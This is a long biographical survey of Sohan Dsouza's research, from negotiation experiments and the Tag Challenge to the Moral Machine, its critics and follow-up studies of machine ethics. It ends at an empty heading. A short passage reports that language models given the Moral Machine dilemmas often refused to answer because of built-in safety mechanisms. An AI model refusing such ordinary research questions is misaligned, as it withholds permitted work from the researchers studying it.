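# Sohan Dsouza: his work on crowdsourcing, the Moral Machine and online influence operations

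## Education and early research in Abu Dhabi, to 2015

Sohan Dsouza is a software engineer and computational social scientist. Computational social science uses large digital datasets, online experiments and simulation to study human behaviour. Much of his work in that field relies on crowdsourcing, which means getting a task done or collecting data through many volunteers who answer an open call, usually online. His best-known work is the Moral Machine, a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where the public chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. Its dilemmas derive from the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about whether one may cause one death to prevent several. More recently, he has worked in London, investigating covert influence operations.

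Dsouza's CV at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists a bachelor's degree in computer information systems from the Illinois Institute of Technology, a Global MBA in IT management from the S.P. Jain Centre of Management, and a master's in informatics from the British University in Dubai, in association with the University of Edinburgh. He also worked in industry as a software engineer and operations analyst, according to his MIT Media Lab profile, which names no employer. The first research post on his CV is research engineer at the Masdar Institute of Science and Technology in Abu Dhabi, where he worked with three laboratories: one for electric vehicles and automotive systems, one for social computing and artificial intelligence, and one for interactive artificial intelligence. The CV gives no dates, but his articles from 2013 to 2015 place him at Masdar.

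### Iyad Rahwan and the negotiation studies

Dsouza met Iyad Rahwan, his main collaborator of these years, in Dubai. Rahwan, a computer scientist with a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Melbourne, was lecturing at the British University in Dubai by 2007. His research there concerned software that argues and bargains over prices, as *BUiD studies Computer Negotiations* (2007) reported. Rahwan and a colleague, Sherief Abdallah, supervised Dsouza's master's dissertation, which earned a distinction in May 2009. By 2013 Rahwan headed the computing programme at Masdar and led its social computing laboratory, where Dsouza was a research engineer.

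In his dissertation, *Empirical Studies in Computer-Mediated Interest-Based Negotiations*, D'Souza (2009; the surname is also spelled Dsouza) described a dilemma negotiators face. Negotiators who explain their underlying goals make it easier for the other side to propose something acceptable, but they also expose their strategy and perhaps their dependence on a deal. That year he, Rahwan, Abdallah and two others published a conference paper on the same subject, *The effects of goal revelation on computer-mediated negotiation*. A journal article followed in 2013 with Dsouza as first author.

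For *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation*, Dsouza, Gal and colleagues (2013) had 22 people from the Boston area play Colored Trails, a computer board game for research on bargaining. Two players each have a piece on a five-by-five board of coloured squares, seven coloured chips, and a goal square that the opponent cannot see. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each leftover chip, and a player who falls short loses 15 points for each square still to go. The players trade chips by taking turns making take-it-or-leave-it offers. Ten subjects could only make, accept or reject offers. The other twelve could also respond to an offer by asking the proposer for their goal. The proposer could then reveal it or make a different offer, and the software did not allow lies.

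People who were asked about their goal revealed it more than half the time, and at least one goal was revealed in 43% of the games. (The article also counts 39 games with one revelation and ten with two, which is hard to reconcile with that percentage and a total of 65 games.) In games where a player revealed a goal, the pair gained an average of 49 points over what they would have had without negotiating, compared with 32 for pairs who played the same games without being able to ask about goals. Across all 65 games, the average gain was 72 points with that option and 62 without it. Sixteen games ended in agreement only when players could ask about goals, and seven only when they could not.

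In games where a goal was revealed, most of the gain went to players who needed the other's chips to reach their own goal. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that these dependent players tend to reveal their goals when asked, and that their partners usually use the information to help them. The evidence for a benefit across all games is weaker than the article's wording suggests. The article gives a p-value of 0.04, but the reported t statistic, 1.60 over 65 games, misses the usual 5% threshold even on a one-sided test. The rules also banned lying, which is a risk in real negotiations.

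The article's other half is a rule for a software agent that must decide whether to ask. Let P be the probability that the other player will reveal the goal. The agent should ask if

P × B(reveals) + (1 − P) × B(refuses) > B(current offer),

where each B is the benefit the agent can expect in that case. Dsouza and colleagues estimated P with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, which they trained on the recorded games. In practice the agent asked only when P was at least 44%. Its average benefit came to −5.04 points, against −6.4 for a model of how people decide. Both averages are negative, which means a score below what the player would have had without negotiating, but the agent's shortfall was smaller. Dsouza and colleagues calculated these figures from the recorded games, so the agent never faced a live opponent.

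### The Tag Challenge

By then Rahwan's laboratory was also working on a larger version of the same problem, how to get strangers to share information they have some reason to withhold. The model was the 2009 DARPA Network Challenge, also called the Red Balloon Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tethered ten weather balloons at random places across the United States and offered a prize to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours.

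The MIT team paid people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) describes how whoever found a balloon received a fixed sum, the person who had recruited the finder got half as much, that person's recruiter got half of that, and so on up the chain. However long the chain, the total stays below twice the finder's reward, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2.

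In the Tag Challenge, which the US State Department funded, teams searched for people instead of balloons. On 31 March 2012, five volunteers playing jewel thieves went about Bratislava, London, New York, Stockholm and Washington for 12 hours, one in each city. The organisers released a mug shot of each at 8:00 am local time. To win the $5,000 prize, teams had to submit photographs of the suspects that showed a code on their T-shirts. The suspects did not hide, but they kept moving. The one in New York started at Columbia University, had breakfast at a café, took the subway to the World Trade Center site and went shopping.

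Dsouza belonged to the winning team, CrowdScanner, whose members came mainly from Masdar and the University of Southampton. None of them was in a target city. The team found the suspects in Bratislava, Washington and New York and submitted the photographs at about 11:18, 15:23 and 19:07 local time, according to *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* (Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, 2013). The London and Stockholm suspects got away. The nearest competitor found one suspect, much later in the day, according to UC San Diego's *Global Manhunt Pushes Limits of Social Mobilization*.

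CrowdScanner promised to give the prize money to people who photographed suspects or recruited others. Anyone who photographed a suspect would get $500, and the person who had invited them would get $100. Recruiters would also get $1 for each of the first 2,000 people overall who signed up through a personal referral link. With five finds and 2,000 referred sign-ups, CrowdScanner would pay out $5,000. With three finds, the most it could pay was $3,800.

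CrowdScanner paid recruiters so that even selfish participants would have a reason to recruit others. Every extra searcher lowers a participant's own chance of the $500, so rewarding only finders gives people a reason to keep quiet. One rival, TeamRave, made that mistake by offering the finder the whole $1,000 share for a suspect and recruiters nothing. CrowdScanner's terms loosely followed the balloon scheme, but paid only one step up the chain and put the rest of the money into sign-ups.

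It is harder to tell how much the payments helped, because Rahwan and colleagues don't report how many people joined through referral links. Most visitors reached the team's website from a post on Slashdot, a technology news site, and from comments that the team left in forums. Fewer than 50 people "liked" its Facebook page. Two of the three finders were already interested in crowdsourcing. A computer science graduate found the Bratislava suspect, and David Alan Grier, president of the IEEE Computer Society and host of a podcast on crowdsourcing, found the one in Washington. The message seems more likely to have reached enthusiasts than to have spread through a long chain of paid referrals.

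Rahwan and colleagues attributed the win largely to credibility. Someone with a valid photograph has to know that a team exists, trust it to pay, and expect it to win, since a losing team has no prize to share. CrowdScanner publicised each find immediately, which made it look like the likely winner and so the sensible team to send the next photograph to. Its most aggressive rival, Tag Team, sent unsolicited tweets to people and organisations in the target cities, but few people responded. Tag Team's Twitter following jumped from 37 to more than 12,000 practically overnight, apparently through purchased accounts. Somebody sent CrowdScanner four copies of an executable file instead of photographs, possibly to attack its systems.

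The credibility explanation fits these events, but it comes from the winners and rests on a single contest. The article ends by claiming that such methods can find, in under 12 hours, anyone who is not deliberately hiding. That goes well beyond the result, since two of the five suspects were not found all day, though neither was hiding. One of them was in London, even though the Southampton members lived only an hour away.

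Dsouza's role in this work is unclear. He is second of the article's eight authors, after Rahwan, and the text uses "we" throughout to describe the work. The team designed and built a web application with the referral links and an Android app for viewing mug shots and submitting photographs. The article does not credit either to anyone in particular, though Dsouza, as a research engineer with a background in software, would have been an obvious person to build them. The successful finders preferred to send the winning photographs by email instead of using these tools.

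### Testing the limits of mobilization

The contest gave the team data on social mobilization, the recruitment of large numbers of people through their social ties for a task spread over many places. In *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) used the data to ask whether people who are short of time broadcast a message to everyone they know or pick out acquaintances who are closer to the target. Alex Rutherford, Manuel Cebrian and Rahwan share lead credit for the paper, and Dsouza is fourth of eleven authors.

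They collected 2,181 tweets about the contest and kept 1,263 after filtering, leaving out the competing teams' own. They counted a tweet as targeted if it mentioned a particular user. In the last days before the contest, the share of targeted tweets rose to about 70%, and about 65% of the users mentioned in those tweets were within 25 km of the centre of a target city. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly 46% of messages directed to someone within that distance.

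London and New York attract a lot of the world's communication anyway, so the 46% needs a baseline. Rutherford and colleagues built one from a random walk, a simulation in which a message moves by chance among 280 metropolitan areas across all continents. At each step the message stayed in its city with probability 0.39, and the number of flights between two cities set the odds of a move between them. After a million steps, the message had spent 5% of its time in the five target cities, which is the share of traffic they would get if nobody aimed messages at them.

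Rutherford and colleagues then added deliberate targeting to the simulation. With probability g, the message ignored the flight numbers and moved to the connected city closest to a target. Otherwise, it moved as before. The simulation came close to the observed 46% when g was 30%, so the paper states that about one message in three was targeted. Rutherford and colleagues regard 30% as a lower bound because the simulated message can use any link to a target city, however weak, and real people cannot.

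Flights are the weak part of this model. Rutherford and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found that flights between cities track Twitter ties better than distance does, and because no single platform covers the whole world. But airlines route many flights through transfer hubs for reasons that have little to do with who writes to whom. People in the five cities also had more reason than others to hear and tweet about the contest, and their local tweets would push the share above 5% even if nobody directed messages to those cities. The team reran the model with only North American and European cities and still needed substantial targeting, which partly answers this objection. The safer finding is that, as the day approached, a growing share of tweets addressed particular people, and a growing share of those people were in the right cities. The paper also calls its tweets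 representative of the much larger flow of private messages but reports no test of that.

In their other study, *The limits of social mobilization*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues examined whether the MIT team's success in the 2009 balloon hunt was a fluke. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2013, after two years of work in Rahwan's laboratory. Dsouza (2013) noted in the blog post *Limits of Social Mobilization* that he was third author. The researchers divided the continental United States into 7.8 million one-square-kilometre cells, filled them with census data, and simulated the balloon hunt 500 times.

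Each simulated search begins with a burst of recruits at MIT. Every active recruit looks around for balloons, waits for a random delay that averages 1.5 days, and then recruits others. Most of the new people live nearby, but about three in ten can live anywhere in the country, which spreads the search beyond the crowded cities. On average, an active recruit brings in only 0.89 active recruits. Because this number is below 1, each chain eventually dies out, after about 1/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 9 people for each person at the start.

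All ten balloons were found in 89% of the searches. The median successful search took 2.3 days, close to the roughly 48 hours the MIT team needed from the start of its recruiting. These results depend on generous assumptions. Each recruit also alerts 400 "passive" recruits, who sign up nobody but report any balloon they see, and everybody can spot a balloon within 2 km. The most active Facebook users had 400 friends, about twice the average. Rutherford and colleagues found that the search needed at least 200 passive recruits per person and the full 2 km to have a reasonable chance of success.

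Passive recruits do most of the searching. The real MIT team began with 164 direct recruits. If each led to about nine active recruits, there would be some 1,500 in all, and with 400 contacts each, around 600,000 people would be on the lookout. Something like this did happen in 2009, when people outside any recruitment chain reported five of the ten balloons. But Rutherford and colleagues concede that mass media would affect the data in much the same way as passive recruitment. This weakens their main conclusion, that the hunt could have succeeded without mass media, because nobody measured how many passive recruits came through friends and how many through the news.

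Their call for caution is better supported. Failed attempts at mobilization attract little attention, so anyone who judges the method by its famous successes will overrate it. Researchers can rarely correct for this selection bias with experiments, because they cannot stage a national balloon hunt hundreds of times. They can repeat a simulation that often, and even with every setting near its practical limit, about one simulated search in nine failed. Some successful searches took far longer than the median, which matters in a search for a missing child.

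In the same simulations, Rutherford and colleagues found that targets are easiest to find at middling densities, between about 1,100 and 13,500 people per square kilometre. Searchers reach dense areas easily, but a target is harder to notice in a crowd. By this measure, a fugitive would be harder to find in Midtown Manhattan than in Asbury Park, a small town on the New Jersey coast. The result depends on how fast the difficulty of spotting someone grows with population. The team had no direct measurement of this rate, so it borrowed one from research on how wages and crime grow with city size. The model also leaves out moving targets, so it has little bearing on the Tag Challenge.

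### CloudThink

Dsouza's other work at Masdar concerned cars. *CloudThink* (Wilhelm, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) presents an open platform that collects data from vehicles and shares it with outside applications under the driver's control. Dsouza is fifth of seven authors, from institutions in Singapore, the United States, Switzerland and the UAE, and the paper does not list their individual contributions.

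A small device called the CARduino plugs into a car's diagnostic port and sends readings such as speed, engine revolutions and position to a server over the mobile network. Drivers without one can use a smartphone app with a cheap Bluetooth adapter. A second server controls which applications can see which data and logs every access, and drivers can grant or withhold permission through a web dashboard. Carmakers already offered similar services, but mostly as closed systems. Wilhelm and colleagues hoped that their system would become a common standard. In 2015 it was still at an early stage, with a prototype application store and a few demonstrations, including remote door locking and working out a car's gear ratios from 10,000 km of driving data.

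## Building the Moral Machine at MIT, 2015 to 2018

By 2015 Rahwan was leading Scalable Cooperation, a research group at the MIT Media Lab that is no longer active. According to the Media Lab's *Reimagining human cooperation in the age of social media and artificial intelligence*, the group studied how new technology can help very large numbers of people coordinate and solve problems. This was close to the subject of the Tag Challenge. Dsouza joined Rahwan at MIT as a research assistant and was working on the Moral Machine by early 2016.

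### The team

Dsouza's closest collaborator was Edmond Awad, a computer scientist who had also come from Masdar, where he finished a doctorate in 2015. Awad joined Rahwan's group as a postdoc that year, according to KSJ (2018), MIT's science journalism programme, and earned an MIT master's degree in 2017. The other two members of the original team were psychologists, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and Azim Shariff, later of the University of British Columbia. They and Rahwan had already surveyed people about self-driving cars. The three reported in *Science* in 2016 that people approve of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

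*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the project's main paper, published in *Nature*, contains the clearest record of who did what. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon planned the research and designed the experiment with Awad and Dsouza. Awad and Dsouza built the platform and collected the data. They analyzed the data with Shariff and two researchers who joined later, Richard Kim of Rahwan's group and Jonathan Schulz of Harvard. All eight authors, including the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, interpreted the results and wrote the paper.

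In his master's thesis, *Moral Machine*, Awad (2017) calls Dsouza "the main co-designer and co-developer" of the website. He also thanks Pai-Ju Chang, who is not an author of the *Nature* paper, for contributing significantly to the site's development. Ars Electronica's exhibition credits list Awad, Dsouza and Chang as developers. Henrich, by contrast, told CIFAR for *Making a moral machine* (2018) that Rahwan and Awad "did most of the heavy lifting". But he joined for the cross-cultural analysis, when the site was already collecting data, so his remark is weak evidence about who built it. None of these sources shows how Awad and Dsouza divided the programming.

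### The website

Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff came up with the Moral Machine in a bakery near MIT, about six months before their *Science* article appeared. Rahwan took the idea to Awad and Dsouza, who spent a month trying out designs and settled on a survey modelled on online personality quizzes. Awad and Dsouza tell the story in *Inside the Moral Machine*, which they published on the same day as the *Nature* paper.

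The team used a quiz format to attract unpaid volunteers who would bring their friends. They wanted to vary many features of an accident at once, which takes far more answers than researchers can afford to buy on survey platforms. In the Tag Challenge, CrowdScanner had promised recruiters money. The Moral Machine instead gave visitors a shareable picture of their own moral choices, which Awad calls a "personality mirror".

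The site opened on 23 June 2016 as a companion to the *Science* article and crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza were flying to a conference in Chicago that day and could not work on it until they landed. They worked in the taxi over a mobile hotspot, in the hotel lobby and through most of the next day. Over the following months they kept increasing the site's capacity, which proved necessary when it reached the front page of Reddit twice in early October. Popular YouTubers filmed themselves playing it, and it spread on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK, for which the team had made sharing buttons in the local language.

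Awad and Dsouza built the site with Meteor, a framework for interactive web applications, and ran it on a cloud hosting service. The software drew each dilemma when it was needed by placing icons of people, animals and vehicles over a fixed background, so nobody had to prepare millions of pictures.

In the main mode, called Judge, visitors decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. They could click for a written description of each outcome. The site switched the left and right positions at random and played a short animation between dilemmas to let visitors clear their minds. After 13 dilemmas, visitors learned which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could also opt out of the research or, from October 2016, answer a survey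 about their background and beliefs.

Two other modes served the project's second aim, public discussion. In Design, visitors built their own dilemmas, and in Browse they could view, "like" and discuss other people's. The team later added a Classic mode with three traditional trolley problems. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team translated the site into nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each language, two bilingual native speakers translated the text from English and back again, a standard way to catch changes of meaning.

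### How the site generated dilemmas

The site had 20 characters, from a baby in a stroller to a criminal, a doctor and a cat. Each session contained two dilemmas on each of six factors and one completely random dilemma. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Awad and colleagues count the possible pairs of groups for each factor:

| Factor | The two groups | Possible pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
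| Species | Humans and the same number of pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | Characters of higher and lower perceived status | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters and their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger and older characters of the same gender | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter and less fit characters of the same gender | 461 |
| Number | A group, and the same group with one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

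The count for gender dilemmas, for example, is 791. Each one uses one to five pairs drawn from seven types, such as girl and boy or female and male doctor, and a type can appear more than once. If "no pair" counts as an eighth type, there are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to fill five places, but the case where all five are empty is excluded.

The site varied three more factors in every dilemma. Either group could be the one that dies if the car stays on course, which doubles the total. The choice could be between passengers and pedestrians, with either group in the car, or between two groups of pedestrians, which triples it. There could be no crossing signal, or a signal that made a group's crossing legal or illegal, which triples it again. The six counts in the table add up to 1,421,927, and multiplying by 18 gives about 25.6 million dilemmas. More than four-fifths of these concern the number of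 victims, but visitors didn't see more of them than of any other kind, because the site drew two dilemmas for each factor in the table.

### The results in *Nature*

By December 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues compared the nine factors by calculating the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each. For age, this is the probability that visitors spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly one, averaged over the other features of the dilemma.

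In a hypothetical example, visitors judge 1,000 dilemmas between a young group and an elderly group. In 500 of them the young group is in the car's path, and visitors spare it 350 times. In the other 500 the elderly group is in the car's path, and visitors spare the young group 400 times. Overall the young survive in 750 dilemmas and the elderly in 250, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers show a preference for inaction. Groups that would die only if the car swerved survive 150 + 400 = 550 times, and groups in its path survive 450 times, a difference of 0.10. Researchers can separate the two effects because the site randomly chooses which group is in the car's path.

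The measured effect of age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four such dilemmas. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. Visitors also tended to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, and had weaker but clear preferences for women and fitter people. The preference for inaction was only 0.06, or about 53 choices to 47. This surprised the researchers, according to *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, because philosophers and lawyers treat the difference between acting and not acting as very important. When the team compared single characters, visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog.

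The direction of each preference is more reliable than its place in the ranking of the nine factors, which depends partly on the study's design. In the data the team analysed, a gender dilemma always set women against men, and an age dilemma always set younger people against older ones. Real accidents could also involve two groups of the same age. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues acknowledge that giving such cases equal weight would halve the effects of species, status, gender, age and fitness, and increase those of law, inaction and being a passenger or pedestrian.

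The team then calculated the nine preferences for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries that France has influenced. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

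Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues do not claim to know the causes. The number of respondents per country ranges from 101 to 448,125. At one session per person, 101 respondents would judge only about 200 dilemmas on age, so the position of a country with few respondents is much less certain than the cluster map suggests.

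Dsouza built an online "visualization tool to explore results from the analysis", according to MIT Media Lab. This is the only part of the project that a source credits to him alone. The tool is probably the companion website to which Awad and Dsouza direct readers who want to explore the data by country.

The respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27% of those who gave their details were women. The team reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education. All the preferences kept their direction and order except the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in technology. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence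 of what societies want.

### Objections and replies

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Roughly half had to choose between groups, while the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose spared women, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

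In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Bigman and Gray also pointed out that a forced choice between Black and white people might reveal racial bias, but that nobody would conclude from this that the public wants racist cars.

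Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), with Dsouza again as second author. They objected that the first survey used the word "kill" for the two unequal options but not for the equal one, which could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The second study used more neutral wording, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

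They also published new data from the site's optional survey, in which users had set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among 585,531 users, most answers still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. The most common answer for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues took this discrepancy as a sign of a hidden bias that people would not want cars to act on.

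Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier forced choices, so the sliders were not a neutral test either. The results were similar when the team counted only sliders that users had moved, but the starting point could still have influenced where they ended up. On gender, fitness and status, both sides' data largely show that people prefer equal treatment when asked directly. The results differ mainly on age. About 80% in the first survey wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider answers clearly favoured the young. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results also partly support the original study. They closely matched the Moral Machine's and came from samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations, which makes it less likely that the self-selected audience explains the main results, at least in those two countries.

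Other critics thought the dilemmas too far-fetched to matter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the exercise "pure mental masturbation dressed up as moral philosophy". Real accidents rarely offer a choice between two certain outcomes, a car should not be speeding towards a crossing, and its sensors cannot tell whether a pedestrian is an executive. Awad replied that simple cases isolate the principles people use, much as a laboratory experiment changes one thing at a time. He added that cars already distribute risk through ordinary driving and through their design. An SUV, for example, protects its occupants but puts pedestrians and people in smaller cars at greater risk.

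This is a good reason to study how people think about risk, which the Moral Machine did not measure. In the Judge mode, which supplied the study's data, every outcome was certain death. A person who would always save two people over one might still hesitate to swerve for a 5% lower chance of hitting someone, and the data do not show how they would decide. The *Nature* paper concedes that assuming certainty is technologically unrealistic but defends it as necessary to keep the project manageable.

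Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that such dilemmas put people off a technology that could save lives. Awad had already answered a version of this objection in 2017 by citing a study in which people who had heard of the trolley problem for self-driving cars were no more afraid of the cars, and just as willing to buy one, than people who had not. Reading about the problem for the first time also had no noticeable immediate effect, though this does not rule out a slower effect from years of publicity.

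The hardest objection is that what people prefer doesn't settle what cars should do. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the study. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that the commission was wrong, but they warned that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them. A government that gives children no priority should therefore be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. Awad and Dsouza also wrote that they had never proposed using the data to program cars and wanted only to inform a public conversation.

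The *Nature* paper is less consistent on this point. It calls the three strongest preferences potential "building blocks" for machine ethics, and it ends with the hope that communities will decide what is right and that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Readers had some basis for taking the study as a proposal to settle ethics by vote. In a later article, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues gave surveys a more limited role, as a way to learn what citizens expect, and reported that the public's preferences differ from experts'.

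### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers have since given the dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares the human averages with the choices of models trained to follow different moral and economic preferences. In early tests, the models often refused to answer because of their built-in safety mechanisms. This complicates any comparison with the website's visitors, who had to pick a side to move on.

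*SimBench* (2025) instead uses the data to test whether a model can predict how groups of people answer. The researchers tell the model that it is a Moral Machine user, give it a dilemma, and group the human answers by country. A model can do well without a moral view of its own, since the task is to imitate.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agree more closely with human preferences. The improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in size changes the measure by the same proportion, and it held after controlling for model family and reasoning ability. But agreement with average human preferences is a doubtful measure of good judgment. The forced choices favoured executives over homeless people, a preference that users did not endorse on the site's sliders. A model that matched the human answers perfectly would share that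 preference.

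## Further studies of moral judgment and the MIT thesis, 2017 to 2021

While the Moral Machine was still collecting answers, Dsouza and several colleagues tried to turn those answers into a procedure for making decisions.

### A vote on what a car should do

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes basing machines' ethical choices on public opinion, because philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on a set of principles that a programmer could write down. Dsouza is fourth of its seven authors, who come from Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab.

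The system works in four steps. First, the researchers collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes, here 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 each. Software then learns a model of each voter. Each model gives weights to features such as the number of victims and their ages, and adds the weights to score any outcome, including ones the voter never saw. Next, the software combines these into one model of the whole electorate. When a car meets a dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the options, then applies a voting rule to choose one.

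People do not always answer consistently, so the model treats each score as the centre of a bell curve. If a voter's score for A exceeds their score for B by d, they prefer A with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 84%.

Suppose a car can save either three adults or one child, and three voters have these weights:

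| Voter | Weight per person saved | Extra weight per child | Score for three adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

If the system averages the voters' weights, it saves the child, although the adults would win a direct vote two to one. Chloe wins because the average reflects the strength of her preference as well as its direction. But the model infers that strength from how predictable her answers are, and a person can be predictable without caring more than others do.

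Voting rules often pick different winners, so designers would normally face an awkward choice between rules. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that they can avoid this choice. Under their model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first by any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support. The car only has to find the highest score, which is quick. But the theorem applies to the combined model, which in the example no longer contains the two-to-one disagreement when a voting rule is applied.

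The method cannot justify obeying its result. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. That works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most voters share, such as the visitors' preference for executives over homeless people. However, the paper limits the vote to cases that neither a technical solution nor the law can resolve.

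The paper, which Awad and Dsouza co-wrote, is also hard to reconcile with their later statement that they had never proposed using the data to program cars. Noothigattu and colleagues write that the dataset can serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". Perhaps they meant the system only as a demonstration, though they call the approach "quite practical". Other researchers have since extended it. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists possible uses including brake failure in self-driving cars, priorities in kidney exchange and assistance to judges.

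Fourteen answers are very few for estimating one person's weights. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, address this by assuming that members of a group, such as a country, tend to share values. Dsouza is fifth of the seven authors. Their model starts each person near the group's average weights, then adjusts the estimate using the person's own answers. When tested, it learned from the first eight answers of up to 128 visitors and predicted their other five. As the group grew, the model's accuracy improved, both in itself and relative to simpler models that left out either the group or the differences between individuals. Kim and colleagues also examined the response times of 1,727 Americans, who took longer over dilemmas that the model rated close to 50–50. This suggests that the model captures something of how hard a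 choice feels, as well as which option people choose.

### Blame when a person and a machine share the driving

Dsouza is the fourth of eight authors on a study of how people assign blame after a crash. It first appeared as a preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), and then in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. The details below come from the preprint.

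The study concerns cars with a main driver and a second driver who watches and can step in. In some, a person drives and the machine can override the person, as in Toyota's "Guardian Angel", while in others the machine drives and a person must be ready to take over, as with Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, the researchers added ordinary cars, fully autonomous cars, and imaginary cars with two human drivers or two machines.

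Participants read about a crash that killed a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve away. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers pooled the two ratings because they did not differ significantly. They also counted the car and its manufacturer together as the machine's side.

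The main analyses of the three studies cover 786, 382 and 586 people. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and whether the driver was human or a machine made no significant difference. When both had made a mistake, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and at least 13 in the second. Having a human backup seems to have reduced the blame on the machine. As main driver, it scored 68 for blame when its backup was another machine, but 57 when the backup was a person. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain why they blamed it less.

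In the third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The difference shrank to about two points and was not statistically significant. The effect may therefore not extend to dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, perhaps because people disagree about what counts as a mistake in them.

In the United States, juries decide many of the civil claims that follow a crash. Awad and colleagues argue that if jurors react as the participants did, manufacturers will pay too little when a crash involves both a system failure and an inattentive driver, and will have less reason to fix their systems. They suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to correct this. The concern is reasonable, but jurors hear evidence, receive legal instructions and deliberate together, whereas the participants rated short written stories on their own.

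Awad and colleagues also cite press coverage of a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016 as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck, but the coverage focused on the driver and spread an unfounded rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. However, the same crash helped motivate the study, so it is not an independent test.

### The trolley problem in 42 countries

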